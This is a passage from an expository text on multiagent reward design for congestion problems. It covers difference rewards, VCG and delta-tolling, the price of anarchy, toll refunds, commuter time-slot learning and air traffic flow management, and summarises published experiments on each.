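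VCG payments and difference rewards also share a mathematical structure. The organiser can add any amount to a participant's VCG payment without changing the incentives, as long as that amount depends only on the other participants' reports. Similarly, the designer of a difference reward can subtract any term that the agent can't influence. This freedom matters when deciding what to do with the money.

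### Delta-tolling: a toll without the comparison

To charge an exact marginal-cost toll, a city would have to know how each road would have run without each car. Sharon, Hanna and colleagues (2017), in *Real-time Adaptive Tolling Scheme for Optimized Social Welfare in Traffic Networks*, propose a shortcut called delta-tolling. The toll on a road is its current travel time minus its travel time when empty, multiplied by a constant β:

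toll = β·(t − T).

The shortcut relies on a standard formula from traffic engineering, the Bureau of Public Roads function. It gives the travel time on a road with v cars as t = T·(1 + α·(v/c)^β), where c measures the road's capacity and α and β are constants. Everything in front of v^β can go into a single constant a, so that t = T + a·v^β. The marginal-cost toll is the number of cars times the slope of this function:

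v·(dt/dv) = v·(β·a·v^(β−1)) = β·a·v^β = β·(t − T).

The formula no longer contains the capacity or α. A common value of β is 4, so if a road that takes ten minutes when empty currently takes twelve, the toll should equal the value of eight minutes. A sensor that measures travel time on a road is enough to set that road's toll.

Tolls that respond immediately can make traffic swing back and forth, as it did when the four drivers all switched together, because each group of drivers reacts to the toll produced by the previous group's traffic. To dampen the swings, the scheme moves each toll only a small fraction of the way from its current value to its new one. In the simulations, a fraction of about one ten-thousandth worked best. Larger steps brought back the swings, and much smaller ones kept the tolls too low to have much effect.

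Sharon and colleagues tested delta-tolling on the road networks of Sioux Falls and downtown Austin, using two kinds of traffic model. The simpler one computes travel times directly from the formula above. With β = 4, the tolls led to the known optimum, which was only slightly better than untolled traffic. Average travel time fell from 20.74 to 19.95 minutes in Sioux Falls and from 21.92 to 21.78 minutes in Austin.

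The more detailed model also includes traffic lights and queues that back up into other roads, and drivers can change their route at every junction. The gains were much larger in this model. At the best values of β, average travel time fell by 19% in Sioux Falls, from 24.74 to 19.92 minutes, and by 24% in Austin, from 20.67 to 15.64 minutes. The paper reports these gains as 24% and 32% because it divides the time saved by the travel time with tolls.

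The toll formula does not describe this second model, so the tolls were not proven optimal, and the best β for Austin was 2 instead of 4. The improvement seems to come mainly from keeping roads below the point where queues spill over. The simulated drivers also knew all tolls and travel times and always chose the cheapest route. Their departure times were fixed, so the tolls could not change when they left.

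### The price of anarchy

Researchers measure the damage from selfish choices with the price of anarchy, the total travel time in the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest possible total travel time. A value of 1 means selfish choices do no harm. It is 552/498, or about 1.11, in the six-traveller network and 16/13, or about 1.23, in the four-driver town. Difference rewards bring it down to 1 in both.

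Marginal-cost tolls lead to the optimum when traffic consists of very many cars, each a tiny share of the total, and delays rise smoothly with traffic. With few drivers, even just two, the same tolls can be worse than no tolls.

Two drivers each have a road near home and can also take the road near the other's home, which adds a 1.5-minute detour. The delay on each road in minutes equals the number of cars on it. If both drivers use their own road, each trip takes 1 minute and the total is 2 minutes. If both use the other's road, each trip takes 2.5 minutes and the total is 5 minutes.

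Without tolls, the drivers leave this swapped arrangement. A driver who returns to the near road shares it with the other and needs 2 minutes instead of 2.5. The other driver then moves to the empty road near their own home, and both reach the best outcome. With difference rewards, the first driver never moves, because the difference cost is 3 for returning (the driver's own 2 minutes plus the extra minute for the other driver) and only 2.5 for staying. The price of anarchy is therefore 1 without tolls and 2.5 with them. If the detour takes just under two minutes, the price of anarchy is almost 3 with tolls and still 1 without.

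The proof of alignment still holds in this example, because the first driver's return would raise the total from 5 to 5.5. Only the second driver's response would then bring it down to 2. The earlier game with two agents had the same kind of trap, but here the local reward lets the drivers escape it, because a selfish driver is willing to temporarily raise the total.

A larger population removes this trap. Suppose 1,000 drivers live near each road and each car adds a thousandth of a minute to the delay. In the swapped arrangement, a driver has a difference cost of about 3.5 on the far road and 2 on the near one, so the drivers return to their near roads one after another. Results about city traffic with tens of thousands of cars therefore don't apply to a team of five robots.

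The price of anarchy also depends on which delays the designer counts. Shilov, He and colleagues (2025) point out in *Invariant Price of Anarchy* that a fixed delay outside the network changes the ratio but not the travellers' behaviour. For example, if each of the six travellers first had to spend 100 minutes on an unavoidable road, the ratio would fall from 1.11 to 1.05, although the new link would do as much harm as before. Shilov and colleagues propose instead measuring how much each traveller saves compared with the cost at which they would give up the trip.

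They also show that it matters how a planner combines these savings. The planner can add them up, multiply them or look only at the traveller who saves least, and which of these makes sense depends on how far one person's costs are comparable with another's. In case studies on a small example and the Zurich network, efficiency ratings for the same tolls differed substantially depending on the assumptions. A designer of difference rewards faces this choice when writing G, and one who adds up travel times is treating a minute as equally important for everybody.

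### When the agents have to pay

Including 22 minutes of other packets' delay in a router's difference reward does no harm to the router, because the reward is only a number in a learning algorithm. A human driver would have to pay for those minutes. If a minute is worth one unit of money, each of the six travellers at the even split pays a toll of 22 on top of 83 minutes of travel, for a total cost of 105. Without tolls, each travels for 92 minutes and pays nothing, so the toll saves each traveller nine minutes but leaves them worse off by 13 units.

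Naroditskiy and Steinberg show that this difficulty is general. If congestion costs grow at least in proportion to traffic, marginal-cost prices raise at least as much revenue as the total cost of the remaining congestion. In the worst case, VCG payments equal everything the participants gain from travelling. This may suit a company that wants to earn money from a road, but a city that wants to make its residents better off has to return the revenue.

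The refund must not cancel the toll. If each of the six travellers got their own toll back, they would again compare 81 minutes with 83 and take the new link. Dividing the revenue equally works better. At the even split, the revenue is 6 × 22 = 132, so each traveller gets 22 back and has a final cost of 83. A traveller who then takes the new link pays a toll of 50 instead of 22, which raises the total revenue to 188 but each refund to only about 31. That traveller's final cost would be about 100, so staying is still better.

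In a small group, equal shares can weaken the incentive because a person's own choice affects the revenue and therefore the refund. Naroditskiy and Steinberg avoid this with a rule that Bailey and Cavallo developed for other kinds of allocation. Each person receives an equal share of the revenue that the organiser would have collected without that person, which is the same kind of comparison a difference reward uses. The refund doesn't depend on the person's own report, so it leaves the incentives intact.

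In the example with Ann, Bob and Cara, the organiser collects 3 each from Ann and Bob. If any one of the three were absent, the other two would both travel and pay 2 each, so the revenue would be 4. Each person therefore receives a third of 4, including Cara, who stays at home. The organiser returns 4 of the 6 units and must not give the other 2 to the participants.

For a single road, Naroditskiy and Steinberg prove that the share of revenue returned approaches 100% as the number of participants grows, again provided that delay does not grow exponentially. With 20 participants, the guaranteed share is about 60% if congestion rises in proportion to traffic and about 40% if it rises with the square of traffic. On a network of roads, the rule can pay out more than the organiser has collected, because removing one person sometimes raises the revenue, from 8 to 12 in one of their examples. A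 modified rule prevents a deficit by basing each refund on the lowest revenue that the person could have caused. When every driver has a negligible effect on traffic, it is enough to refund the revenue in equal shares.

Even with refunds, a city may not be able to toll every driver, since road pricing tends to meet public opposition. Sharon, Albert and colleagues, in *Traffic Optimization for a Mixture of Self-Interested and Compliant Agents* (2018), therefore consider a voluntary scheme. Drivers are paid to join and in return accept tolls that steer their choice of route, while everyone else continues to take the fastest route. They ask how many drivers must join for the network to reach its optimum.

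How many drivers must join the scheme depends on which routes are fastest at the optimum. Drivers outside the scheme will use only those routes, so members have to fill the others. In the four-driver town, the narrow road is faster at the optimum, so the two drivers on the wide road have to be members. In the six-traveller network, all six have to join, because at the even split anyone outside the scheme would take the new link to save two minutes.

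Real road networks needed a smaller share of members. Sharon and colleagues computed the smallest sufficient share for six standard test networks, using the simpler kind of traffic model.

| Network | Time saved at the optimum | Drivers who must join |
|---|---|---|
| Sioux Falls | 3.82% | 13.04% |
| Eastern Massachusetts | 3.04% | 19.73% |
| Anaheim | 1.75% | 19.76% |
| Chicago, simplified | 2.31% | 27.29% |
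| Philadelphia | 3.39% | 49.59% |
| Chicago region | 5.09% | 53.34% |

The required share was higher in larger networks, where the optimum uses more routes that are not the fastest. The share also assumes that the right drivers join, since members on one side of a city cannot fill routes on the other. If too few join, finding the best routes for them is computationally intractable in general. The time savings are small, although the delta-tolling experiments suggest that this kind of model understates the benefit of tolls when queues block other roads.

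Drivers on the slower routes give up time so that others can travel faster. Gollapudi, Kollias and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness and Optimality in Routing*, examine how unequal the optimal routing can be when the number of drivers is finite. They measure inequality by dividing the longest travel time by the shortest among drivers with the same start and destination. In the four-driver town, the ratio at the optimum is 4.5/2 = 2.25.

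When delays are proportional to traffic, nobody's journey at the optimum can take more than three times as long as another person's. If a road has x cars and a delay of a·x, one more car raises the total delay on it by a·(2x + 1), which is at most three times the current delay. If somebody's journey took more than three times as long as another person's, moving them to the other person's route would lower the total, so the routing would not be optimal. For delays that grow with a power d of traffic, the limit on this ratio is 2^(d+1) − 1, or 31 for the fourth-power formula common in traffic engineering, although this is a worst case and not a forecast for an ordinary city.

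Selfish routing can be fairer. Gollapudi and colleagues show that the best equilibrium among selfish drivers keeps the ratio at or below 2^d, but total travel time can be up to d + 1 times the optimum. A designer who cares about this inequality has to include it in G or spread the burden in another way. When companies run several vehicles between the same two places, one option is to assign them routes in turn, from best to worst. If every company has w vehicles, this reduces the worst-case ratio between companies' average travel times by a factor of about w.

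## Commuters choosing when to leave

The drivers in the tolling experiments could change their route but not their departure time. In *Aligning social welfare and agent preferences to alleviate traffic congestion* (2008), Tumer, Welch and Agogino studied the opposite case, in which simulated commuters all use the same road and each has an agent that picks one of nine time slots for the trip. If too many pick the same slot, some are still on the road in the next slot, taking up room that other drivers need. In the basic bar problem, crowding on one night did not carry over to the next.

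### How a jam spills into the next slot

Each slot has a capacity c, which was 250 in the experiments with 1,000 drivers. Let k be the number of drivers on the road in a slot, including any left over from the slot before. If k is at most c, they all finish their trip. For larger k, Tumer and colleagues tried two rules:

- linear: c drivers finish;
- nonlinear: c·e^(−(k−c)/c) drivers finish.

With 300 drivers in a slot, 250 finish under the linear rule and 50 are left for the next slot. Under the nonlinear rule, only 205 finish and 95 are left over. Every driver in the slot is equally likely to be left over.

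Under the linear rule, a jam makes people late, but 250 drivers still get through in each slot. Under the nonlinear rule, a jam also reduces the number who get through. If all 1,000 drivers picked the fifth slot, the linear rule would clear them in four slots. The nonlinear rule would let about 12 finish in the fifth slot and about 69 by the end of the ninth. Tumer and colleagues consider the nonlinear rule closer to real traffic, where jams form almost at once and take longer to clear.

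As in the bar problem, each agent keeps an estimated reward for every option and updates the estimate for the one it picked. The learning rate is 0.5, so the new estimate is the average of the old one and the latest reward. For the next trip, the agent uses epsilon-greedy selection with an exploration rate of 0.05, picking the slot with the highest estimate 95% of the time and a random slot otherwise. Because the latest reward makes up half of the estimate, a single noisy reward can change it a lot.

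### The city manager's objective

The first system objective takes the view of a city manager who wants traffic to flow at popular times:

G = w₁S(k₁) + … + w₉S(k₉), with S(k) = k/e up to capacity and c·e^(−k/c) above it.

The weights w are 1, 5, 10, 15, 20, 15, 10, 5 and 1, peaking at the end of the working day. S measures throughput, which under the nonlinear rule equals the number of drivers who finish in the slot, divided by e. The best plan puts 250 drivers in each of the three middle slots and splits the other 250 in any way between the two slots with weight 10.

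The local reward was w·S(k) for the slot the driver picked, and the team reward was G. For the difference reward, the default was to be absent:

Dᵢ = Σ wⱼ·[S(kⱼ) − S(kⱼ without driver i)],

where the sum runs over the nine slots. Most terms are zero. Removing a driver changes only the slot that the driver picked and, if it was over capacity, the following slots until the jam clears.

Suppose that, under the linear rule, 300 drivers are in the middle slot. Another 150 have picked the next slot, and 50 left over from the middle slot bring its total to 200. One of the 300 could leave a slot later instead.

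| | Stay in the middle slot | Leave one slot later |
|---|---|---|
| Local reward | 1,506 | 1,104 |
| Difference reward | −0.5 | 5.5 |

If the driver moves, the middle slot has one car fewer and the next slot still has 200, because one fewer driver spills over into it. G rises by 6.0, which equals the gap between the two difference rewards. The local reward, however, is much higher for staying. It remains higher in the middle slot than in a full neighbouring slot until the middle slot holds about 322 drivers.

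In the experiment with the linear rule, drivers with the difference reward soon came close to the best possible G. Those with the local reward improved for about 70 rounds and then got worse. They started with random choices and gradually discovered the valuable slots. For a while about the right number of drivers chose those slots, but then too many did. Drivers with the team reward still chose almost at random after 400 rounds, because the actions of the other 999 obscured the effect of their own.

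With the nonlinear rule, the local and team rewards did about as badly as before. The difference reward still led to nearly optimal results, but more drivers finished late, in the seventh and eighth slots.

### The drivers' own objective

The second objective starts from what the drivers want. If driver i aims to arrive in slot tᵢ and arrives in slot aᵢ, that driver's timeliness is

Lᵢ = e^(−(aᵢ−tᵢ)²/b).

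A driver's timeliness is 1 if they arrive in their intended slot and falls towards 0 the earlier or later they arrive, at a rate set by the constant b. G is now the sum of all drivers' timeliness, and the local reward is the driver's own timeliness. All 1,000 drivers want the middle slot, but only 250 can finish in it.

The difference reward again compares the total with and without the driver:

Dᵢ = Lᵢ(z) − Σ [Lⱼ(z₋ᵢ) − Lⱼ(z)],

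where the sum runs over all other drivers. It is the driver's own timeliness minus the timeliness that the driver costs everyone else, much like a congestion toll.

Suppose 300 drivers are in the middle slot under the nonlinear rule, the neighbouring slots have room, and arriving one slot off target is worth 0.9. A driver in the middle slot has a 68% chance of getting through on time and an expected timeliness of 0.97, so a selfish driver stays. But with one driver fewer, about 1.5 more of the others would get through on time. Counting this effect on the others, the driver's expected difference reward is 0.82, so leaving one slot early, for 0.9, is better.

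To compute this reward exactly, someone would have to work out how traffic in all later slots would have changed without the driver. Tumer and colleagues used an estimate instead:

Dᵢ ≈ e^(−(aᵢ−tᵢ)²/b) − Σ e^(−(j−tᵢ)²/b), with j running from sᵢ + 1 to aᵢ,

where sᵢ is the slot the driver picked. The sum charges a late driver for taking up room in each further slot. For a driver who finishes in the chosen slot, there is nothing to sum and the estimate equals the driver's timeliness. For a late driver, the last term of the sum cancels the first term of the formula. Arriving one slot later than planned therefore brings a reward of zero, and longer delays bring a negative one. In effect, agents learn to avoid slots in which they would get stuck.

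The estimate is not exactly aligned with G. A driver who happens to get through an overcrowded slot is not penalised, even though someone else lost the place. In the example, the estimate for staying averages 0.68, so like the exact reward it favours leaving early. If arriving one slot off target were worth only 0.5, the estimate would favour the crowded slot, even though the exact reward for staying there would be 0.09. Tumer and colleagues consider the estimate accurate near the best traffic pattern, where almost no one gets stuck.

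| Objective used to build the rewards | Objective used to score G | Spill rule | Local reward | Team reward | Difference reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| City manager's | City manager's | Linear | Rose for about 70 rounds, then fell | Near random | Near optimal |
| City manager's | City manager's | Nonlinear | Poor | Near random | Near optimal |
| Timeliness | Timeliness | Nonlinear | 0.75–0.8 | No improvement | 0.9 |
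| Timeliness | City manager's | Nonlinear | Worse than random | No improvement | High |

Across all these tests, Tumer and colleagues report that the difference reward reached 93–96% of the optimum, the team reward 63–68%, random choices 62–64% and the local reward 48–72%. The timeliness scores of 0.9 and 0.75–0.8 fall outside these ranges, so the exact percentages deserve some caution. The difference reward came first in every row of the table.

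### Are the drivers better off by their own measure?

Tumer and colleagues describe it as counterintuitive that drivers who aimed for the difference reward had better timeliness than drivers who aimed for timeliness itself. G is the sum of all drivers' timeliness, so a score of 0.9 with the difference reward, against 0.75–0.8 without it, means that the average driver was more punctual. Tumer and Proper (2013), in *Coordinating actions in congestion games*, report the same for averages in two types of congestion game.

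The size of this gain depends on the spill rule. Tumer and colleagues mention in a footnote that under the linear rule, drivers with the local reward also came close to the best total timeliness. A likely reason is that drivers who spill over from the middle slot into a slot with room arrive when they would have arrived had they picked that slot, so total timeliness stays the same. Selfish crowding lowers total timeliness most when a jam also reduces the number of drivers who get through.

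An average also doesn't show who gains. Even in the best plan, 250 drivers arrive on target, 500 miss it by one slot and 250 by two. A driver in one of the outer slots might have done better under the selfish pattern, and could often still do better by leaving at the popular time while everyone else follows their agent's advice. Tumer and colleagues acknowledge that nothing in their scheme prevents drivers from doing this. Tumer and Proper found that performance declined gradually as more agents "defected" to their own original measure.

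Milchtaich, an economist at Bar-Ilan University, points out that if all players give other people's payoffs the same small positive weight, each can end up with a lower payoff than if all were completely selfish. He asks when this can happen in congestion games. Difference rewards give the effect on others full weight, which can also backfire, as it did for the two drivers who had swapped roads.

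Real commuters need a reason to follow the advice. The US Federal Highway Administration (FHWA) describes Metropia, an app that gives travellers points for leaving outside the busiest period. In earlier versions, the points depended partly on how much a traveller contributed to congestion, which is close to what a difference reward measures.

### When G is the wrong measure

In the last row of the table, drivers with a difference reward built from timeliness also scored well on the city manager's objective, which none of them had tried to raise. All the drivers wanted the slot to which the city manager gave the highest weight, and with 250 places per slot, the two objectives have exactly the same best plans. This is a simpler explanation than the one given by Tumer and colleagues, who see the result as a sign that difference rewards promote good behaviour in general. The test shows that the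 difference reward led drivers close to a plan that was best by both measures, but not that a difference reward built from one objective is aligned with another.

The two objectives favour different choices once drivers want different things. Suppose one driver's shift starts in the second slot, which has weight 5, while the three middle slots are full and the seventh, with weight 10, has room. Under the city manager's objective, the driver's difference reward is 1.8 for the second slot and 3.7 for the seventh, so the agent will send the driver to work five slots late. The agent has learned correctly, since the move raises G, but this G has no term for when anybody needs to arrive. A later chapter, *Traffic Congestion Management as a Learning Agent Coordination Problem* (Tumer, Welch and Agogino, 2009), discusses how changing the measure of system performance alters the ranking of the rewards,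 and how to adapt a reward built for timely arrivals to maximise throughput instead.

G can also have the right form but the wrong numbers. Chiu and Ferguson (2025), in *Robustness of Incentive Mechanisms Against System Misspecification in Congestion Games*, study how errors in the road model can limit a designer's ability to steer traffic with tolls. Such errors can also undermine a difference reward. If a slot has a capacity of 200 but the designer's G uses 250, each driver from the 201st to the 250th still gets a positive reward for joining, even though under the nonlinear rule these 50 drivers cut the number who get through from 200 to 156.

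Kreindler (2024), in *Peak-Hour Road Congestion Pricing*, argues that the amount of congestion doesn't directly measure how inefficient traffic is. A full road may carry many people who have good reasons to travel at that hour. He ran a field experiment in Bangalore that charged commuters according to when or where they drove, and tracked their trips by GPS. He found that they valued their time highly and were moderately inflexible about their schedules. In a working version of the study, *Peak Hour Road Congestion Pricing*, commuters who faced a peak-hour charge left about three to four minutes earlier on average in the period before the morning peak, and made as many trips as before.

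By contrast, when an agent moves a driver by several slots, the only penalty under the city manager's objective is the difference in weights. Kreindler also estimates that delay in Bangalore rises linearly with traffic density. This is a reason not to assume that real jams always do the exponential damage on which the largest gains depended, although Kreindler's delay and the 2008 model's spillover are different quantities.

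Simulators can make the choice of objective explicit. The Coexistence Project simulates human drivers and automated vehicles that choose routes on the same network. A human driver's reward is minus their own travel time. For an automated vehicle's reward, the designer sets four weights, including one for its own travel time, one for the average travel time of its group and one for the average of other groups. By changing these weights, the designer can make the vehicles selfish or altruistic, for example.

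Commuters can share the gains unevenly even when the total is correct. In the 2008 model, an agent that has settled on a slot returns to it on at least 95% of trips, and neither objective rewards taking turns, so the same commuters would keep arriving two slots off target.

### Beaches, lanes and resource abstraction

Later tests kept the crowding but dropped the spillover. In the beach problem, tourists start out evenly spread along a beach divided into sections. At each step, a tourist stays put or moves one section to the left or right. A section with x visitors and capacity c adds x·e^(−x/c) to G, the same formula as for a night at the bar. In the lane problem, from the 2009 chapter, cars change lanes in the same way. A lane with weight w adds w/e to G if it is at or under capacity, and w·e^(−x/c) if it is over. A car in a lane at or under capacity doesn't affect G, so its difference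 reward is zero.

One common version of the beach problem has 100 tourists, six sections with a capacity of six each, and five steps in which to move. The best possible G is 11.04, reached with six tourists on each of five sections and 70 on the last. An even spread scores 6.2. As in the bar problem, the best plan leaves most of the crowd with almost no reward.

*Resource Abstraction for Reinforcement Learning in Multiagent Congestion Problems* (Malialis, Devlin and Kudenko, 2016) proposed an alternative to the difference reward for such problems. The designer divides the sections into groups. A tourist on a section within its capacity receives that section's value as a reward. A tourist on an overcrowded section instead receives minus the value of its group, computed as if the group were one section with the combined visitors and capacity.

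Rădulescu, Vrancx and Nowé (2017), in *Analysing Congestion Problems in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, explained why this helps. When one tourist too many joins a section in a full group, the reward drops to about −2 if the section forms a group of its own, and to about −11 if the group has five sections. Tourists therefore prefer to overcrowd the smallest group. As the crowding gets worse, the penalty shrinks towards zero. Once 70 tourists are on a section that forms its own group, they lose almost nothing by staying, whereas moving to a full section in a full group of three sections would bring a reward of −6.6. With this grouping, the crowd gathers on one section and stays there, as the best plan requires.

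Malialis and colleagues reported that their grouping method beat difference rewards. In the beach problem with 100 tourists, their best grouping scored 11.04, and difference rewards matched that score only when tourists had 15 or more steps to move. With 1,000 tourists and 20 sections, no method reached the optimum in five steps. With ten or twenty steps, the best grouping came close and difference rewards scored clearly lower.

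They found the same ranking in the lane problem, with 500 cars on nine lanes. When simulated accidents halved the capacity of two lanes and changed some of the weights, performance with resource abstraction dropped and then recovered fully. Performance with difference rewards dropped only a little but remained below the optimum. Resource abstraction also stayed ahead when a quarter of the drivers never changed lanes.

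Rădulescu and colleagues repeated the test with 100 tourists and five steps and could not confirm the result. In their runs, difference rewards were among the best methods, along with every grouping that included a section on its own. In the 2016 study, difference rewards had levelled off at about 8. Rădulescu and colleagues also found an error in the 2016 paper's formula for the beach, which subtracted x·e^(−(x−1)/c) instead of (x − 1)·e^(−(x−1)/c). The error reduces the formula to a negative multiple of the section's value, so the reward is lowest when a section holds exactly its capacity. A copy of the 2016 paper posted in 2019 has the correct formula but still reports the lower score. Neither paper establishes whether the error affected the experiments, and Rădulescu and colleagues did not repeat the test with nine lanes.

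The experimenters tested both methods on a small road network with the same shape as the one with six travellers, where 50 drivers choose among three routes that share some roads. When each road has a capacity of five and uses the value formula from the beach problem, the best plan sends 42 drivers along one outer route and four along each of the other two, giving a G of 5.22. Difference rewards reached this optimum, but resource abstraction did not, whether the experimenters grouped whole routes or single roads. One grouping did worse than both the local and the team reward.

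The grouping method overcrowds some resources and fills the rest exactly to capacity. The best plan for this network doesn't fit that pattern, because no road carries exactly five cars. With a version of the lane formula, the best plan was to overcrowd the route through the middle link. A grouping that put this route on its own then reached the optimum, as did difference rewards. The same grouping had done worst with the beach formula, so a designer would have had to know the best traffic pattern to choose it. For the difference reward, the experimenters only had to subtract one car from each road on the driver's route and recalculate the value of those roads.

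## Air traffic flow: when the comparison is costly to compute

Unlike the small road network, air traffic has no simple formula for what one agent changed. If aircraft in one area had flown further apart, the effects could appear hours later elsewhere, and an engineer would have to simulate the traffic again to find them. Tumer and Agogino (2007) faced this computational burden when they applied difference rewards to simulated US air traffic in *Distributed Agent-Based Air Traffic Flow Management*.

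A flight plan is a sequence of fixes, which are points on the map. Tumer and Agogino placed one agent at each of a set of fixes instead of one in each aircraft. With more than 40,000 flights a day, there would have been very many aircraft agents, each with too few trials to learn from. An agent at a fix sets the "miles in trail", the distance that aircraft must keep from each other as they approach. A larger distance lets fewer aircraft through, which reduces congestion beyond the fix but delays the aircraft behind it. The agents do not handle collision avoidance, and aircraft keep a safe distance whatever the setting.

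A local reward based only on delays at an agent's own fix would give the agent no reason to hold aircraft back, because the congestion it could prevent is further along the route.

### Delay against congestion

Controllers divide the airspace into sectors, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sets a capacity for each, based partly on how many controllers are available. The system objective combines a delay penalty B with a congestion penalty C:

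G = −[(1 − α)·B + α·C]

B = Σ (t − τₛ)·kₛₜ, summed over all sectors s and all times t after τₛ

C = Σ a·e^(b·(kₛₜ − cₛ)), summed over all sectors s and all times t when kₛₜ is at least cₛ.

Here kₛₜ is the number of aircraft in sector s at time t, cₛ is the sector's capacity, and τₛ is the time by which most aircraft would have left the sector if no agent had intervened. If three aircraft are still in the sector ten minutes after τₛ, they add 30 to B at that time step. In the experiments, a was 50 and b was 0.3, so a sector adds 67 to C when it is one aircraft over capacity, 224 when it is five over and 1,004 when it is ten over.

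The weight α was usually 0.5. When it was 1, G had no delay term, and every method set distances so large that no traffic got through. G has no term for fairness between airlines.

### One simulation per agent

The aircraft counts come from FACET, a NASA simulator that moves each aircraft forward in time along its flight plan. On a computer of the time, FACET took 15 minutes to simulate a day with 60,000 flights.

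The team reward requires one simulator run per learning step. The exact difference reward requires an additional run for each agent, so 20 agents need 21 runs. With a full day of traffic, a single learning step would take more than five hours. Tumer and Agogino used smaller scenarios in which a run took seconds, but learning took about two thousand steps.

Computing the aircraft counts takes nearly all this time. Once FACET has produced them, evaluating the penalty formulas takes microseconds. Tumer and Agogino therefore estimated only what the counts would have been under the default action, and put those estimates into the exact formula for G.

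To do this, each agent keeps a table of the average counts that followed each of its own actions. Write f(z) for the counts in the current run, E[f | zᵢ] for the average over past steps in which agent i took the same action as now, and E[f | cᵢ] for the average over steps in which it took the default action. The estimated counts under the default are

f(z) − E[f | zᵢ] + E[f | cᵢ].

For example, suppose a sector with a capacity of 20 held 21 aircraft on average when an agent set a distance of 50 miles, and 24 when it set none. In the current run, the agent set 50 miles and the sector held 22. If the default is no added distance, the sector would have held an estimated 22 − 21 + 24 = 25 aircraft under the default, which can be calculated without running the simulator again. The congestion penalty is 91 for 22 aircraft and 224 for 25, so the agent gets credit for reducing the penalty by 133,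 before weighting by α and accounting for the effect on delay.

An agent that has learned to prefer another action rarely takes the default, so E[f | cᵢ] may be estimated from few samples. As an alternative, Tumer and Agogino replace it with the average over all past steps, which makes the default roughly the agent's average action. If the agent in the example chose 50 miles two thirds of the time and no added distance otherwise, the overall average is 22. The estimate becomes 23 aircraft, and the credit falls to 32 points. This version uses more data but, like the average default in the bar problem, relies on a mean-field approximation.

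Both versions assume that the agents' effects on the counts are additive, so that one agent's setting removes the same number of aircraft from a sector whatever the others do. If the effects are not additive, the reward is no longer exactly aligned with G. Both versions also assume that agents choose independently. But all the agents learn over the same steps, so an action that one agent starts to favour late in training tends to coincide with better choices by the others. The averages can then give that agent credit for the others' improvement.

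### What the estimates achieved

The first experiments had 300 aircraft, 200 of which passed through one congested area over four simulated hours. In a harder version, the other 100 passed through a second, less congested area. The agents learned in much the same way as the commuters' agents, but picked a random action 25% of the time.

Tumer and Agogino compared the difference rewards with the team reward and with Monte Carlo estimation, which tries random settings and keeps the best. They describe Monte Carlo estimation as a current industry approach. To make the comparison fair, they also scored the agents by the best settings the agents had found, averaged over 30 trials. The table shows the results for 20 agents and two congestions. Values of G closer to zero are better.

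| Method | Simulator runs | Learning steps | G |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact difference reward | 44,100 | 2,100 | −219.9 |
| Estimate with the overall average | 2,100 | 2,100 | −232.5 |
| Estimate with the default action | 2,100 | 2,100 | −234.4 |
| Exact difference reward, stopped early | 2,100 | 100 | −277.0 |
| Team reward | 2,100 | 2,100 | −412.6 |
| Monte Carlo | 2,100 | – | −639.0 |

The estimates used one twenty-first as many simulator runs as the exact reward and gave a total penalty about 6% higher. When each method was limited to 2,100 runs, many learning steps with an approximate reward gave better results than 100 steps with the exact reward. Those 100 steps still gave better results than 2,100 steps with the team reward. The gap between the two estimates is too small to rank them, since each average has a standard error of about 7.

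The estimates only helped later in training. In the experiment with one congestion, the tables initially held too little data, and agents that used them did no better than agents with the team reward.

Tumer and Agogino report gains of up to 45% over the team reward and 67% over Monte Carlo estimation. They describe these gains as reductions in congestion, but the scores in the table combine congestion with delay. *Multiagent Learning for Black Box System Reward Functions* (Tumer and Agogino, 2009) presents the two estimates in a general form, tests them on a marketing problem as well as on air traffic, and reports a 44% improvement over the team reward.

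### Two agents, one aircraft

The assumption that effects add up fails when several agents control the same aircraft. Agogino and Tumer (2008), in *Regulating Air Traffic Flow with Coupled Agents*, give the example of four agents along one route, each of which can divert half of the aircraft that pass, chosen at random. An agent that treats its effect as independent expects to divert 50% of them. If the other three are already diverting aircraft, only one in eight remains on the route, and the fourth agent diverts just 6.25% of the original traffic. (Agogino and Tumer put the figure at 7%.)

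To fix this, they group agents that share aircraft and keep a separate average for every combination of actions within the group. The comparison still changes only one agent's action, but it now accounts for what the rest of the group did. This requires a larger table, and each combination needs its own data. Two agents with three actions each have nine combinations, but five such agents have 243.

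Agogino and Tumer also replaced the averages with simulations run before training. For each agent, they ran FACET once per action, holding the other agents' actions fixed. The differences between these runs show how the agent's choice changes the counts. If the agents' effects add up, these differences are the same whatever the other agents do. For n agents with m actions each, this takes 1 + m·n runs. This method removes the sampling error but still relies on effects adding up, either between agents or between groups.

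In the main experiments, 40 agents had three actions each and learned for 500 steps. For agents in pairs, the different methods would need the following numbers of runs:

| How the comparison is made | Simulator runs | Main source of error |
|---|---|---|
| Exact, one run per agent | 20,500 | None beyond the simulator's own |
| Averages for each agent | 500 | Little early data; ignores shared aircraft |
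| Averages for each pair | 500 | Even less data per entry |
| Advance runs for each agent | 621 | Ignores shared aircraft |
| Advance runs for each pair | 681 | Ignores effects between pairs |

These experiments again had 300 aircraft, with 75 heading into an area of light congestion and 225 into an area of heavy congestion. Agents set the miles in trail to 0, 25 or 50, held aircraft on the ground for zero, two or four hours, or rerouted 0%, 50% or 100% of them. Delay now meant how much later aircraft arrived than they would have without the agents, and each rerouted aircraft added a fixed penalty of one hour.

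All the difference rewards beat the team reward and Monte Carlo estimation with all three kinds of action. The two baselines did especially badly with ground delays. If every agent orders the same delay, the congestion happens later, so agents need to choose different delays to get a good result. When two agents ordered different delays for one aircraft, the shorter delay applied, so an agent could be rewarded for an order that had no effect.

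*Adaptive Management of Air Traffic Flow* (Tumer and Agogino, 2008) reports gains of up to 80% over the team reward and 85% over Monte Carlo estimation. Taking shared aircraft into account improved performance by up to 20% over the earlier estimates, but it didn't always help. In one test, where rerouted aircraft could create a third area of congestion, group rewards based on advance runs did much better than rewards that ignored the sharing. Group rewards based on averages did not, because the averages were too inaccurate.

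### A learned model in place of the simulator

The 2007 and 2008 experiments did not include a local reward. Proper and Tumer (2012) added one in *Modeling Difference Rewards for Multiagent Learning* and used a faster simulator that handles 26,000 flights a second. Their agents set the miles in trail at fixes around busy airports. G again combined delay and congestion, but congestion now depended on how far the number of landings in the past 15 minutes exceeded an airport's capacity.

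Proper and Tumer trained neural networks to predict the delay and congestion at each airport from the settings of the agents around it, rather than averaging past counts. They added up the predictions to estimate G. An agent's difference reward was the estimate with its actual setting minus the estimate with its distance set to zero. Later work on StarCraft units also learns the comparison from experience.

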